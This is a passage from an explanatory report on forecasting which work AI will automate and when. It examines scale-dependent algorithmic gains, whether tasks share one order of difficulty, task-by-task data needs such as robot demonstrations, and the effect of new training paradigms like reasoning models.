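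The 3,360× figure is fragile because the largest models in the experiments used more than 4 orders of magnitude less compute than the budget it applies to. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves pinned to the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might also narrow the gap. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for selection bias may cut the 22,000× figure by about a factor of ten. The difference in exponents within the tested range is better supported, since the curves fit closely and Droppo and Elibol had already found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech data.

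Scale dependence also makes the measured speed of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so the growth rate on that baseline is zero. Some of the software trend in a compute-centric forecast may therefore come from growing training runs. That part would stop if compute stopped growing, even though a model like Davidson's counts compute and software as separate sources of growth.

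### What scale dependence does to a forecast

A gain that varies with scale breaks the formula for effective compute, but it doesn't by itself change the order of tasks. Suppose each task becomes automatable once a model's loss is low enough, and that an easy task would take an LSTM $10^{16}$ FLOP and a hard one $10^{20}$. The Transformer's advantage is about 8× at the first level and, on the fitted exponents, about 100× at the second, so it needs $10^{15.1}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP. The easy task still comes first, because the Transformer's requirement scales as $C^{0.72}$, which rises whenever the LSTM's requirement $C$ does.

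The distance between them has shrunk from 4 OOMs to 2.9. Davidson and GATE treat the effective FLOP gap as a fixed property of the tasks. If future improvements favour large runs as much as the Transformer did, the gap will narrow as algorithms improve, and AI will cross it sooner, for the same growth in physical compute, than a fixed gap and a single software factor imply.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this dependence. Where the usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, $A$, by training compute, $T$, they consider

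$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. In OOMs, capability is the smaller of the two inputs plus compute. Let both stand at 3, so that capability is 6. If algorithms then advance to 5 while compute stays at 3, the usual model gives 8 and this one still gives 6. A task that requires 7 has to wait until compute reaches 3.5, however good the algorithms are.

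The tasks still keep one order, because the same formula applies to all of them. The edge of each automation region is now a bent line. It runs at 45 degrees while algorithms are the scarcer input and turns parallel to the algorithms axis once compute is scarcer. The edges all bend in the same way and never cross, so the regions are nested. The forecaster would predict the order correctly but get the dates wrong by using the product $A \times T$.

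Cunningham and colleagues write that the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the product formula is misspecified. The experiments don't support so strong a claim about present-day training runs, which are many orders of magnitude larger. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for the pattern, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a long-term limit on compute, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic labs already do. If that explanation is right, the past rate at which algorithms replaced compute reflects the path developers took, and forecasters can't simply reuse it for a world with scarce compute.

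Nobody has yet checked the dependence on scale in models near the frontier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure algorithmic progress from test scores. They write a model's capability as

$$\text{capability} = k \log(\text{training compute}) + b$$

where $b$ rises as algorithms improve. If progress only raises $b$, an improvement saves the same factor at every scale. If it also raises $k$, it saves more in larger runs. Telling the two apart would take frontier models at very different levels of compute, and the researchers say they have too few of them. They assume a constant $k$ and present their results on that basis.

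The available estimates of $k$ come from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The first two generations give 0.18 and 0.20, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12. Expressed as compute savings, these estimates imply algorithmic progress of 5×, 4× and 20× a year, respectively. The researchers can't explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs, and they distrust that estimate. With four models per generation, the difference could be noise.

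None of this tests whether a gain is the same on every task, the condition that decides task order. The LSTM experiments use one task, next-word prediction on one collection of web text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They also note that some innovations, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, make models more useful without improving training efficiency, and that reasoning models add further gains.

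Measurements on paid work are rare. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to complete tasks from their professions with one of 13 language models or without AI. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement to compute and 44% to algorithms, using the model's release date as a proxy for algorithmic progress.

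The benefit of AI also differed by kind of task. It raised earnings, including bonuses for good work, by \$1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only \$0.34 on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants used a plain chat window, so the results may understate what the models could do with tools. These figures also measure the total benefit of AI, so they don't show whether algorithms replace compute at different rates on the two kinds of task. Testing that would require separating the gains from compute and algorithms for each kind, and 13 models released in sequence provide limited evidence for doing so.

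### Do tasks have one order of difficulty?

A forecaster can also look for reordering without measuring compute, by making a table of which AI models can do which tasks. If a single scale determines which tasks a model can do, the tasks can be ordered from easiest to hardest so that every model succeeds up to some point and fails from there on. A model that does a harder task but fails an easier one violates this order.

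In this invented example, the tasks are in order of how many models can do them:

| Model | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Model 3 does task C but fails the easier task B. The table has 15 cases in which a model does one task of a pair and fails the other, and this is the only one that violates the order of difficulty. If success on one task were unrelated to success on another, shuffling the same numbers of successes among the models would produce 1.8 violations on average, so finding only one is weak evidence for a common order. A proper test needs many models and tasks, and repeated attempts, since a model may fail an easy task by bad luck.

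Published work on AI mostly uses a different method, factor analysis, which estimates how many hidden abilities are needed to explain a table of scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with psychology, in which tasks correspond to test questions and AI models to the people taking the test. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes, one where every benchmark (a standard set of test problems) measures a separate ability and another where a single general ability explains everything that scores on different problems have in common.

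Researchers choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor would in random data of the same size. The answers vary:

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | one factor, 75% of the variation |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) | a collection of benchmark responses called WILD | one factor explains almost 70%, up to three pass the test |
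| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) | a matrix of benchmark scores | five factors, or six after allowing for model size |

All three are consistent with more than one order. The general factor probably looks so large partly because of the choice of models. If a table includes both very weak and very strong models, the strong ones score higher on every benchmark, so every pair of benchmarks correlates. Among models of similar overall strength, differences between benchmarks would make up a larger share of the variation. The sixth factor that appears after controlling for model size fits this explanation, though it passes the test only marginally.

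Forecasters also need to know whether benchmarks keep the same order of difficulty across models, which factor analysis doesn't directly test. It uses correlations, which don't reflect how hard each benchmark is on average. If two benchmarks have similar average scores, their order can change from model to model even when they correlate strongly. When one is far harder than the other, the order can stay fixed despite a weak correlation.

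Psychometricians, who study mental tests, have a condition that is closer to the purpose, called invariant item ordering. Questions satisfy it if the same order, from most to least likely to be answered correctly, holds for people at every level of ability. A single hidden ability doesn't guarantee it. The formula behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues introduced, shows why:

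$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

If one benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 1.5 and slope 4, a model reaches 50% on the first at a capability of 1 and on the second at 1.5. It reaches 90% on the first only at 3.2, but on the second at 2.05. The order in which models reach the benchmarks therefore depends on the success rate that users demand, even though a single number describes each model's capability. For a fixed success rate, the order is the same whatever the mix of inputs, so the single-scale assumption can still hold. A forecaster needs to fix the required success rate before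 ordering the tasks.

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They say a single number can't fully describe what AI can do, and chose the formula to see how well the simplest approach would work. It works fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index also accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.

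However, the errors show a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its overall capability predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two components explain most of the variation. The first is roughly the general index. He called the second "Claudiness", a profile strong in coding and weak in vision and mathematics.

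Programming problems are easier relative to image problems for the Claude models than for the Gemini models. The single-scale assumption rules out this kind of reordering. Ho and colleagues read the difference as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. The fit also uses a sparse table, with 1,324 scores filling about a fifth of the cells, so nobody can count order violations directly for most pairs of benchmarks.

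Benchmarks cover only a small part of what people do for a living. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models on text-based work tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, with experienced workers judging the output. The study comes from MIT FutureTech, which also ran the LSTM experiments. The first version, from March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks, and the July revision covers more than 6,000, with over 60,000 evaluations. According to MIT Sloan, workers graded whether each answer was minimally sufficient, average, or better than average without edits.

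Mertens and colleagues distinguish crashing waves, in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, from rising tides, in which it improves gradually on most tasks at once. They found little sign of crashing waves. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at the minimally sufficient standard.

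A broad, gradual rise in performance fits a forecast with a single scale and fuzzy thresholds, in which each task's success rate climbs over several OOMs. It counts against sharp thresholds, at which AI goes from failing a task to doing it reliably. But it doesn't establish that the ranking of tasks stays the same. If success at drafting letters goes from 55% to 80% and success at planning schedules goes from 60% to 70%, both improve but their order reverses.

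The choice of tasks also matters. Mertens and colleagues studied only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, for which the internet supplied the training data and next-word prediction works. They did not include physical tasks such as operating machinery or examining a patient by hand. If data or training methods change the task order, they would probably do so between these physical tasks and the ones in the study.

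### Inputs that have grown together

Even a table with no order violations would leave the main question open. Models trained later generally had more compute, better algorithms and more data, so the models in the table lie close to a single input path.

The two tasks from the swap formula, which need $c + 0.5a \ge 3$ and $c + 1.5a \ge 5$, show the difficulty. If developers have always added 0.25 OOMs of algorithmic progress for each OOM of compute, $a = 0.25c$, and the requirements become $c \ge 2.7$ and $c \ge 3.6$. Each task then has a threshold on compute alone, and every model on the path obeys them. The first three models below are on that path, and the fourth is not:

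| Model | Compute (OOMs) | Algorithms (OOMs) | Task $i$ | Task $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | yes | no |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | no | yes |

A forecaster with data on the first three models would conclude that task $i$ is easier, with no exceptions. Adding a thousand more models from the same path would only strengthen that conclusion. The forecaster needs a model with a different mix of inputs, like the fourth, to see that the exchange rates differ. The same holds for any number of tasks and any values of $s_i$, because along a fixed path every requirement reduces to a threshold on compute. A one-factor model would therefore fit well whether there is a single scale or several inputs that have always grown in step.

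Ho and colleagues find it hard to tell whether compute or algorithmic progress raised capability, because the two are so closely correlated. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress is about 6× a year, based on comparing models within a LLaMA generation, where the recipe is fixed. The figure for models at the capability frontier drops to 2.7× when they estimate the effect of compute from all models at once, and a regression on compute and release date together gives 20×. If the data aren't enough to determine the overall contribution of algorithms, they are unlikely to be enough to determine it for each task.

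The FutureTech study's 2030 projection has the same limit. It extends a trend from a period when all the inputs were growing, so it gives little information about a decade in which, for example, compute kept growing but good training data ran short.

Comparing models with different mixes of inputs is more informative. Ho and colleagues give nearly the same capability score to GPT-4.5 (2.09) and o1-mini in its high-effort setting (2.16). GPT-4.5 was a large conventional model, while o1-mini was a small model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. If a single scale determines which tasks AI can do, the two should succeed and fail on the same tasks, apart from noise. Repeating the comparison for many such pairs would show whether any differences depend on the inputs, for instance whether small models with newer training consistently do better on the same kinds of task.

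Families of models that share a recipe allow a more direct measurement. For each task, a researcher could find the compute that an older family and a newer family each need to reach a fixed success rate, then divide the older family's figure by the newer's. This ratio is the newer recipe's compute-equivalent gain on that task. If the gains agree across tasks to within measurement error, the recipe change has not altered the task order. If the gain is 5× for drafting contracts and 50× for diagnosing faults, tasks whose old thresholds were less than a factor of ten apart may have changed places. The three LLaMA generations, with four models each, are too few to do this well, and the models would need scores on work tasks as well as benchmarks.

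## Estimating data requirements task by task

Training compute can be measured in the same unit for every task, but data can't. An hour of recorded surgery does little to help an AI learn to draft contracts. To place a task on the data axis, a forecaster has to decide which data are relevant, choose a unit for them, and estimate how many units an AI needs to reach the success rate that users demand.

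Most relevant data are of four kinds:

- text, which developers count in tokens;
- recorded work, such as call transcripts, a law firm's past cases or a log of an office worker's keystrokes, with the finished job or the hour as the unit;
- robot demonstrations, which pair camera images with the robot's motor commands, in hours or in trajectories (a trajectory is one attempt from start to finish);
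- practice environments, in which a model attempts problems and a computer checks the results. The unit here is the distinct problem, because compute can supply any number of attempts at each one.

A raw count of demonstrations can mislead, because the hundredth recording of the same mug adds little. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) describes a robot dataset with three numbers: environments, objects, and demonstrations for each pairing of an object with an environment. A dataset with 20 warehouses, 20 crates and 50 demonstrations per pairing has 20,000 in total. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review, concludes that adding varied environments helps training more than just adding more data.

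### How far compute can replace data

For language models, the scaling law from the Chinchilla work shows how much extra compute can make up for missing data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give its approximate form, leaving out constants:

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{1}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, which typically grows in proportion to compute, and $D$ is the amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that both exponents are 0.5 and that a task requires a loss of 0.1:

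| Data (units) | Parameters needed (units) |
|---|---|
| 400 | 400 |
| 150 | about 3,000 |
| 110 | about 46,000 |
| 100 | no number is enough |

At first, a little extra compute can make up for having less data. Each further reduction in data then takes rapidly increasing amounts of compute, and below 100 units of data no amount of compute is enough. A forecast with only a compute threshold is therefore reliable when data are plentiful but fails when they are close to that minimum.

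Developers can also spend compute on making more data. This works well when a computer can tell good synthetic data from bad.

### Software: abundant text and automatic checks

Programmers have published code, manuals and arguments about bugs for decades, and developers train large models on this record along with other text and images. The roboticist Ken Goldberg uses an estimate that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used for training (Goldberg (2025), *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*).

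In software, a model can also write a program, run the tests and learn from the result. Once developers have a problem and tests for it, each further attempt needs only compute, so compute substitutes well for data. The remaining scarce input is a supply of varied problems with tests that reject wrong answers.

Long projects are harder to learn from. If a month of work ends in a single pass or fail, each attempt yields at most one bit of information. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that AI accumulates useful data slowly on tasks where a model takes many steps before it gets feedback on success or failure. A forecaster should therefore give "fix this bug" and "run this software project" separate data requirements, even though both draw on the same library of code.

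### Robot manipulation: success against demonstrations

*Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that people had already written the text that language models learn from, whereas records of a robot's touch, motion and failures don't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator.

Experiments show how success rises with demonstrations on particular tasks. *SuperSuit* (2026) presents a device for recording demonstrations mostly without the robot. Its researchers started with 10 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot remotely, known as teleoperation, and added others from the device:

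| Total demonstrations | Pick and place | Collecting blocks | Stacking crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| 110 | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| 210 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| 410 | 100% | 75% | 65% |

To estimate a data requirement from a column, the forecaster fits a curve and extends it. On crate stacking, failures fell from 60% to 35% between 110 and 410 demonstrations. If the failure rate follows a power law, its exponent is about −0.41, and reaching 90% success would take about 8,700 demonstrations. Collecting 410 took about 13 hours, so at that rate 8,700 would take roughly 280. The estimate is loose because each stacking figure rests on 20 trials and the projected dataset is about 20 times the size of the largest one tested.

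Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, ran more than 100 training runs in simulation to see how the requirement depends on the precision a task demands. In one task a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole. They found that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations, $N$, and that the power shrinks as the fit gets tighter. With 10 mm of clearance the exponent is −0.72, so doubling the data removes about 39% of failures. With 4 mm it is −0.19, and doubling removes about 12%. Their fitted lines give these requirements, if their logarithms are to base 2, as the fitted values imply:

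| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 350 | 3,300 |
| 7 mm | 630 | 10,000 |
| 5 mm | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 mm | 5,300 | 25 million |

The training sets ranged, for example, from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so most of the right-hand column is extrapolated. The fall in the exponent is more certain than the exact counts. Xu and colleagues also propose that $\log N$ grows in proportion to $1/(P-c)$, where $P$ is the clearance and $c$ is a limit the system can't get below, 2.35 mm for the peg. The fit is very close, but they chose $c$ to make it close, and each curve has only five or six points.

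They found that $c$ is lower when the robot has a camera on its wrist or a better expert to imitate. A developer might therefore gain more from adding a camera than from collecting more demonstrations, and a data requirement measured with one set of sensors doesn't carry over to another.

More demonstrations don't always improve a robot's success rate. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a robot hand's success at inserting a parcel rose from 27% with 50 demonstrations to 44% with 100 and 100% with 297. At double speed, success was not strongly linked to the number of demonstrations, although the expert the hand learned from still succeeded 84% of the time. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) compared three learning methods on five simulated tasks and found that for many combinations success didn't rise steadily with more data, and sometimes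 fell. It concludes that a small number of demonstrations can be enough for a robot learning only one task.

### How large the robot shortfall is

The studies above concern single tasks. For a general-purpose robot, forecasters usually compare robot data with the data behind language models. Goldberg wrote in August 2025 that the largest teleoperated dataset held about one year of recordings, against 100,000 years of text and images, a gap of 5 OOMs. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares token counts and puts Open X-Embodiment, a pooled robot dataset, at about 1/200,000 of the size of a large language corpus.

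Datasets have since grown. *Being-H0.5* (2026) reports 14,000 hours of data from 30 types of robot, or 1.6 years of continuous recording. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports 30,110 hours, or 3.4 years. Both totals include simulated recordings.

Goldberg calculates that at current collection rates a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. This assumes that collectors keep adding only one year of data per year. If the data instead double every year, as the two 2026 datasets loosely suggest, they grow by about 0.3 OOMs a year and close the remaining 4.5-OOM gap in about 15 years.

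The target is also a guess, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as many years of experience as a chatbot has of reading. If a hundredth of that were enough, the same growth would supply it in about 8 years. But the variety of the data matters as well as the hours. Goldberg reports that package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling over 100 million packages. Those 22 years are more than six times PrimeSim's total, but they cover a narrow range of work.

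Compute does not appear to be what limits these robots. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the largest manipulation models are trained with about 1% of the compute used for frontier models. Many of the best manipulation models come from laboratories that also build far larger models, so those laboratories could presumably use more compute. Epoch AI concludes that data are a key constraint, but it bases this on experts' opinions and adds that hardware may also be a constraint.

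### Synthetic robot data

Simulators turn compute into robot data, but how much useful data a given amount of compute yields depends on the task. Goldberg says that simulated practice works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for manipulation, where friction and tiny deformations determine whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, also finds the gap between simulated and real interaction especially severe in contact-heavy tasks. More compute therefore brings forward the automation of walking by more than that of dish-washing, so a single scale can't represent the requirements of both tasks.

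Newer methods may improve the rate for manipulation. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) starts from one video of a person doing a task, recovers the motion, and generates demonstrations with different objects and robots. It reports that a robot model trained on these demonstrations performs about as well as one trained on teleoperation data. Generating data still takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train the largest of its Cosmos models, a family that generated training data for its robots. The largest robot-specific training effort Epoch found used about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

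### A model in which work produces its own data

Ambi's machines collect data while they earn money. Farboodi and colleagues, economists at MIT, build a model of a whole economy around this loop. It works as follows:

1. A continuum of tasks, with an index $i$ from 0 to 1, combines into final output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task's output replaces another's. Below 1 the tasks are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes.
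2. People are equally productive at every task. A unit of capital produces $f_i D_i^{\eta}$, where $D_i$ is the data on task $i$, $f_i$ measures how well the task turns data into productivity, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the returns to data. If $\eta$ is 0.2, ten times the data makes machines 1.6 times as productive.
3. Firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Total capital and labour are fixed, so rents and wages adjust until both are fully in use.
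4. Every unit of output adds a unit of data on that task, whoever produced it. Data never wear out. The larger stock feeds back into step 2.

"Automated" here means that machines are the cheaper choice, whereas an automation region records whether AI can do the task at all.

The long-run result depends on whether a lead in data grows or shrinks. Suppose machines do tasks A and B and have ten times as much data on A. They are $10^{\eta}$ times as productive at A, and the market buys $10^{\eta\sigma}$ times as much of it. A's lead shrinks if $\eta\sigma$ is below 1, because A then gains data less than ten times as fast as B, and grows if $\eta\sigma$ is above 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, the lead grows only if $\sigma$ is above 5.

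Farboodi and colleagues prove that when $\sigma \le 1/\eta$, the share of tasks that people do falls to zero in the long run. Suppose machines stopped short of some tasks for ever. People would go on doing those tasks and producing data on them, so the machines' potential productivity there would rise without limit. The price of capital relative to labour stays bounded, so machines would eventually be cheaper, which contradicts the assumption. People train their own replacements. (At exact equality the printed proof breaks down when $f_i$ differs between tasks, so the strict inequality is the safer reading.)

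When $\sigma > 1/\eta$ and tasks differ enough in $f_i$, automation stays partial. Capital flows to the tasks with the most data, which makes it even more productive there and raises its rent. People then become cheaper than machines at marginal tasks, and the automated share can fall even though machines are no less capable. In one of the paper's examples, $f_i$ falls steadily to almost zero along the task index. With $\sigma = 5.5$, the automated share in that example never exceeds about 31% unless it started higher.

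Even full automation comes slowly. For $\sigma < 1/\eta$, the share left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

With $\eta = 0.2$ the exponent is −0.25, so the human share halves each time the total elapsed time grows 16-fold. In Korinek and Suh's power-law scenario, the human share instead shrinks by a constant fraction each year. Slow progress can follow a fast start, and in Farboodi and colleagues' illustration automation tapers off only when around 95% of tasks are automated.

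Data on one task may also help with another, because they share skills or because models generalise. If these spillovers lead from every task to every other through a limited number of links, each of at least some minimum strength, full automation follows for any $\sigma$ and $\eta$.

Spillovers also matter in the short run. Farboodi and colleagues divide tasks into a data-rich core, for which they suggest software, and a periphery that learns little from it. The core can get far ahead, and stronger spillovers within it can delay the periphery by drawing capital away. The formula for when the periphery starts implies that this delay can occur only if $\sigma$ is above 1. A hundredfold rise in core productivity raises the bar for the periphery tenfold when $\sigma = 2$, but lowers it by a factor of 100 when $\sigma = 0.5$.

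### What the model assumes

Apart from some short-run simulations, these results are theorems about the model, and they hold only as far as its assumptions do. Farboodi and colleagues use illustrative values of $\sigma$ and $\eta$ in their figures, so the model gives no dates.

The model assumes an order of tasks. Machines' efficiency with data never rises along the task index and the initial stock of data falls, so machines take over tasks strictly in index order unless spillovers let a later task overtake an earlier one. Compute and algorithms affect every task equally, through the price of capital, and the model puts the differences between tasks into data. The set of tasks is also fixed, though the paper discusses an extension in which people keep a temporary advantage at new tasks because machines have no data on them.

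Physical tasks seem unlikely to share a single $\eta$. The peg experiments give an $\eta$ of 0.72 with 10 mm of clearance and 0.19 with 4 mm if productivity is the inverse of the failure rate, which is close to the assumption that Farboodi and colleagues use to justify their formula. The dividing line for $\sigma$ would then be 1.4 with 10 mm of clearance and 5.3 with 4 mm.

Work doesn't automatically leave usable data, either. Goldberg notes that industry saves little of what its robots record. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge a "cold start" problem for tasks that AI can't yet do. They show how to add a minimum amount of data, $(C_i/f_i)^{1/\eta}$, below which machines produce nothing, where $C_i$ is a task-specific constant. With $\eta = 0.2$, doubling $C_i$ multiplies this minimum by 32. Measured requirements like those for the peg could be used to set the minimum.

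### Whether the bottleneck lasts

In 2023 a reviewer of Davidson's report objected that his formula for effective compute has no term for data. The reviewer expected data to get worse as AI-generated text polluted the web, copyright suits and publishers removed good sources, and professional bodies restricted the use of their members' work. The reviewer cited a 2022 estimate that high-quality text might run out by 2026, and argued that delays could last years and leave many sectors nearly immune to automation, singling out healthcare, which is 18% of the US economy.

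Developers can buy data, generate it or find ways to need less of it. Farboodi and colleagues report that developers now pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training examples, and think this may simply be how a task gets past its cold start. Synthetic data and better algorithms reduce the amount of data people have to supply. Davidson's own suggestion of a FLOP-data gap allows for this, since developers could cross the gap with either compute or data.

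Evidence since 2023 favours the reply for tasks with plenty of text or automatic checks. In the FutureTech study, language models kept improving on written work tasks through 2025, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete has kept growing exponentially. This doesn't show that data stopped mattering. Compute has grown faster than data, and Farboodi and colleagues report a growing view that a shortage of high-quality data holds AI back on specific economic tasks.

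Data for robot manipulation are still scarce because most of the data needed have never been produced, whereas the reviewer feared losing data that already existed. The contrast with software is a modern example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with physical skills people find easy. Spending is narrowing the gap, but the precision experiments suggest that the last few percentage points of reliability could require far more data than the first fifty.

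The MIT model gives some support to both sides. Its slow tail depends on a fixed stock of capital. When Farboodi and colleagues make all tasks alike and let people invest in more capital, data and capital reinforce each other and full automation arrives in finite time. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether spending can keep raising the supply of data for tasks that still need people or machines to act in the real world. If it can, physical tasks may be automated quickly once the data arrive. Epoch AI points out that developers already have far more compute than they can use on robots, so easing the data shortage could bring faster gains than the past trend suggests.

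## Allowing for a change of training method

Compute and data grow by degrees, so a forecaster can extend their trends. A training paradigm works more like a switch, and each one gives a task a compute threshold of its own. Let $\theta_{i,p}$ be the compute that task $i$ needs under paradigm $p$, $A_p$ the year in which the paradigm arrives, and $t(\theta)$ the year in which compute passes $\theta$. The task's date, the earliest on which some paradigm has both arrived and got enough compute, is then

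$$T_i = \min_p\, \max\big(A_p,\; t(\theta_{i,p})\big)$$

Some of these thresholds may be infinite. Before machine learning, programmers had to write the rules a computer followed. Nobody could write rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, so extra computing power didn't help. Under next-word prediction, a task may have an infinite threshold if nobody has recorded the data it depends on. An infinite threshold has no effect on the formula's result, and the task can be automated only under another paradigm. A software factor can't represent the change that makes such a task possible, because an infinite requirement divided by any finite number is still infinite.

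### A new method needs compute too

Researchers may have an idea before anyone has enough compute to use it. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but probably becomes very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this dependence in chess, where they could afford to train many models. They worked in three stages:

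1. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. This is pre-training, the counterpart of next-word prediction.
2. They taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move.
3. They applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward only when every move in the solution was right.

With equal compute in the third stage, models that were better at predicting human moves solved more puzzles. Longer pre-training also made models improve more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In mathematics, a language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same dependence on pre-training.

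Reinforcement learning works only if the model gets some answers right, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. An untrained model almost never gets one right, so the compute threshold under the new paradigm has to include the pre-training that comes first.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning brings new tasks within reach or makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. In the chess experiments, it raised the share of puzzles that models solved on the first attempt. But when Shen and colleagues allowed 16 attempts, reinforcement learning barely improved the larger models and made a few slightly worse. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent and sometimes reinforced wrong ones. Only bringing out new moves could turn an infinite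 threshold into a finite one. The largest pre-training run in these experiments used about $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, nearly a million times less than the largest run at the start of 2025, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

### What reasoning training gained on each benchmark

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through problems in many written steps. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this training. Epoch AI fitted a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT series. It used the curve to estimate how much compute a conventional model would have needed to match o1, then divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, which o1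 was probably built on.

On GPQA diamond, a set of hard science questions, the gain was about 9×. Other pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, gave gains from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. The actual extra training compute was probably under 20%.

The benefit was uneven:

| Benchmark | Can a computer check the answer? | Benefit of reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA diamond (science questions) | yes | about 9× for o1 over GPT-4o |
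| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | yes | for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with long reasoning, 4 times its gain on GPQA |
| GeoBench (guessing where a photo was taken) | yes | little or none |
| Lech Mazur's Writing (short fiction) | no | little or none |

About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had paired results showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. The pattern varied even within mathematics. GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, while Claude models gained more on MATH level 5.

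These differences are large enough to reorder two tasks only if their old thresholds were within 0.6 OOMs of each other for a fourfold difference in gain, or within 1 OOM if one task gains 10× and the other nothing. With Davidson's best-guess gap of 4 OOMs, gains of this size from reasoning training would reorder neighbouring tasks but leave the easiest and hardest where they were.

The estimates rest on guesses about which model each reasoning model came from, leave out other algorithmic progress in the same period, and include the effect of longer reasoning at runtime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times more when its extended reasoning is on. Epoch AI attributes roughly half the gain to training and half to runtime, which on a log scale would split a 10× gain into about 3× each. A forecaster who already uses GATE's runtime multiplier should add only the training half, to avoid counting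 the runtime half twice.

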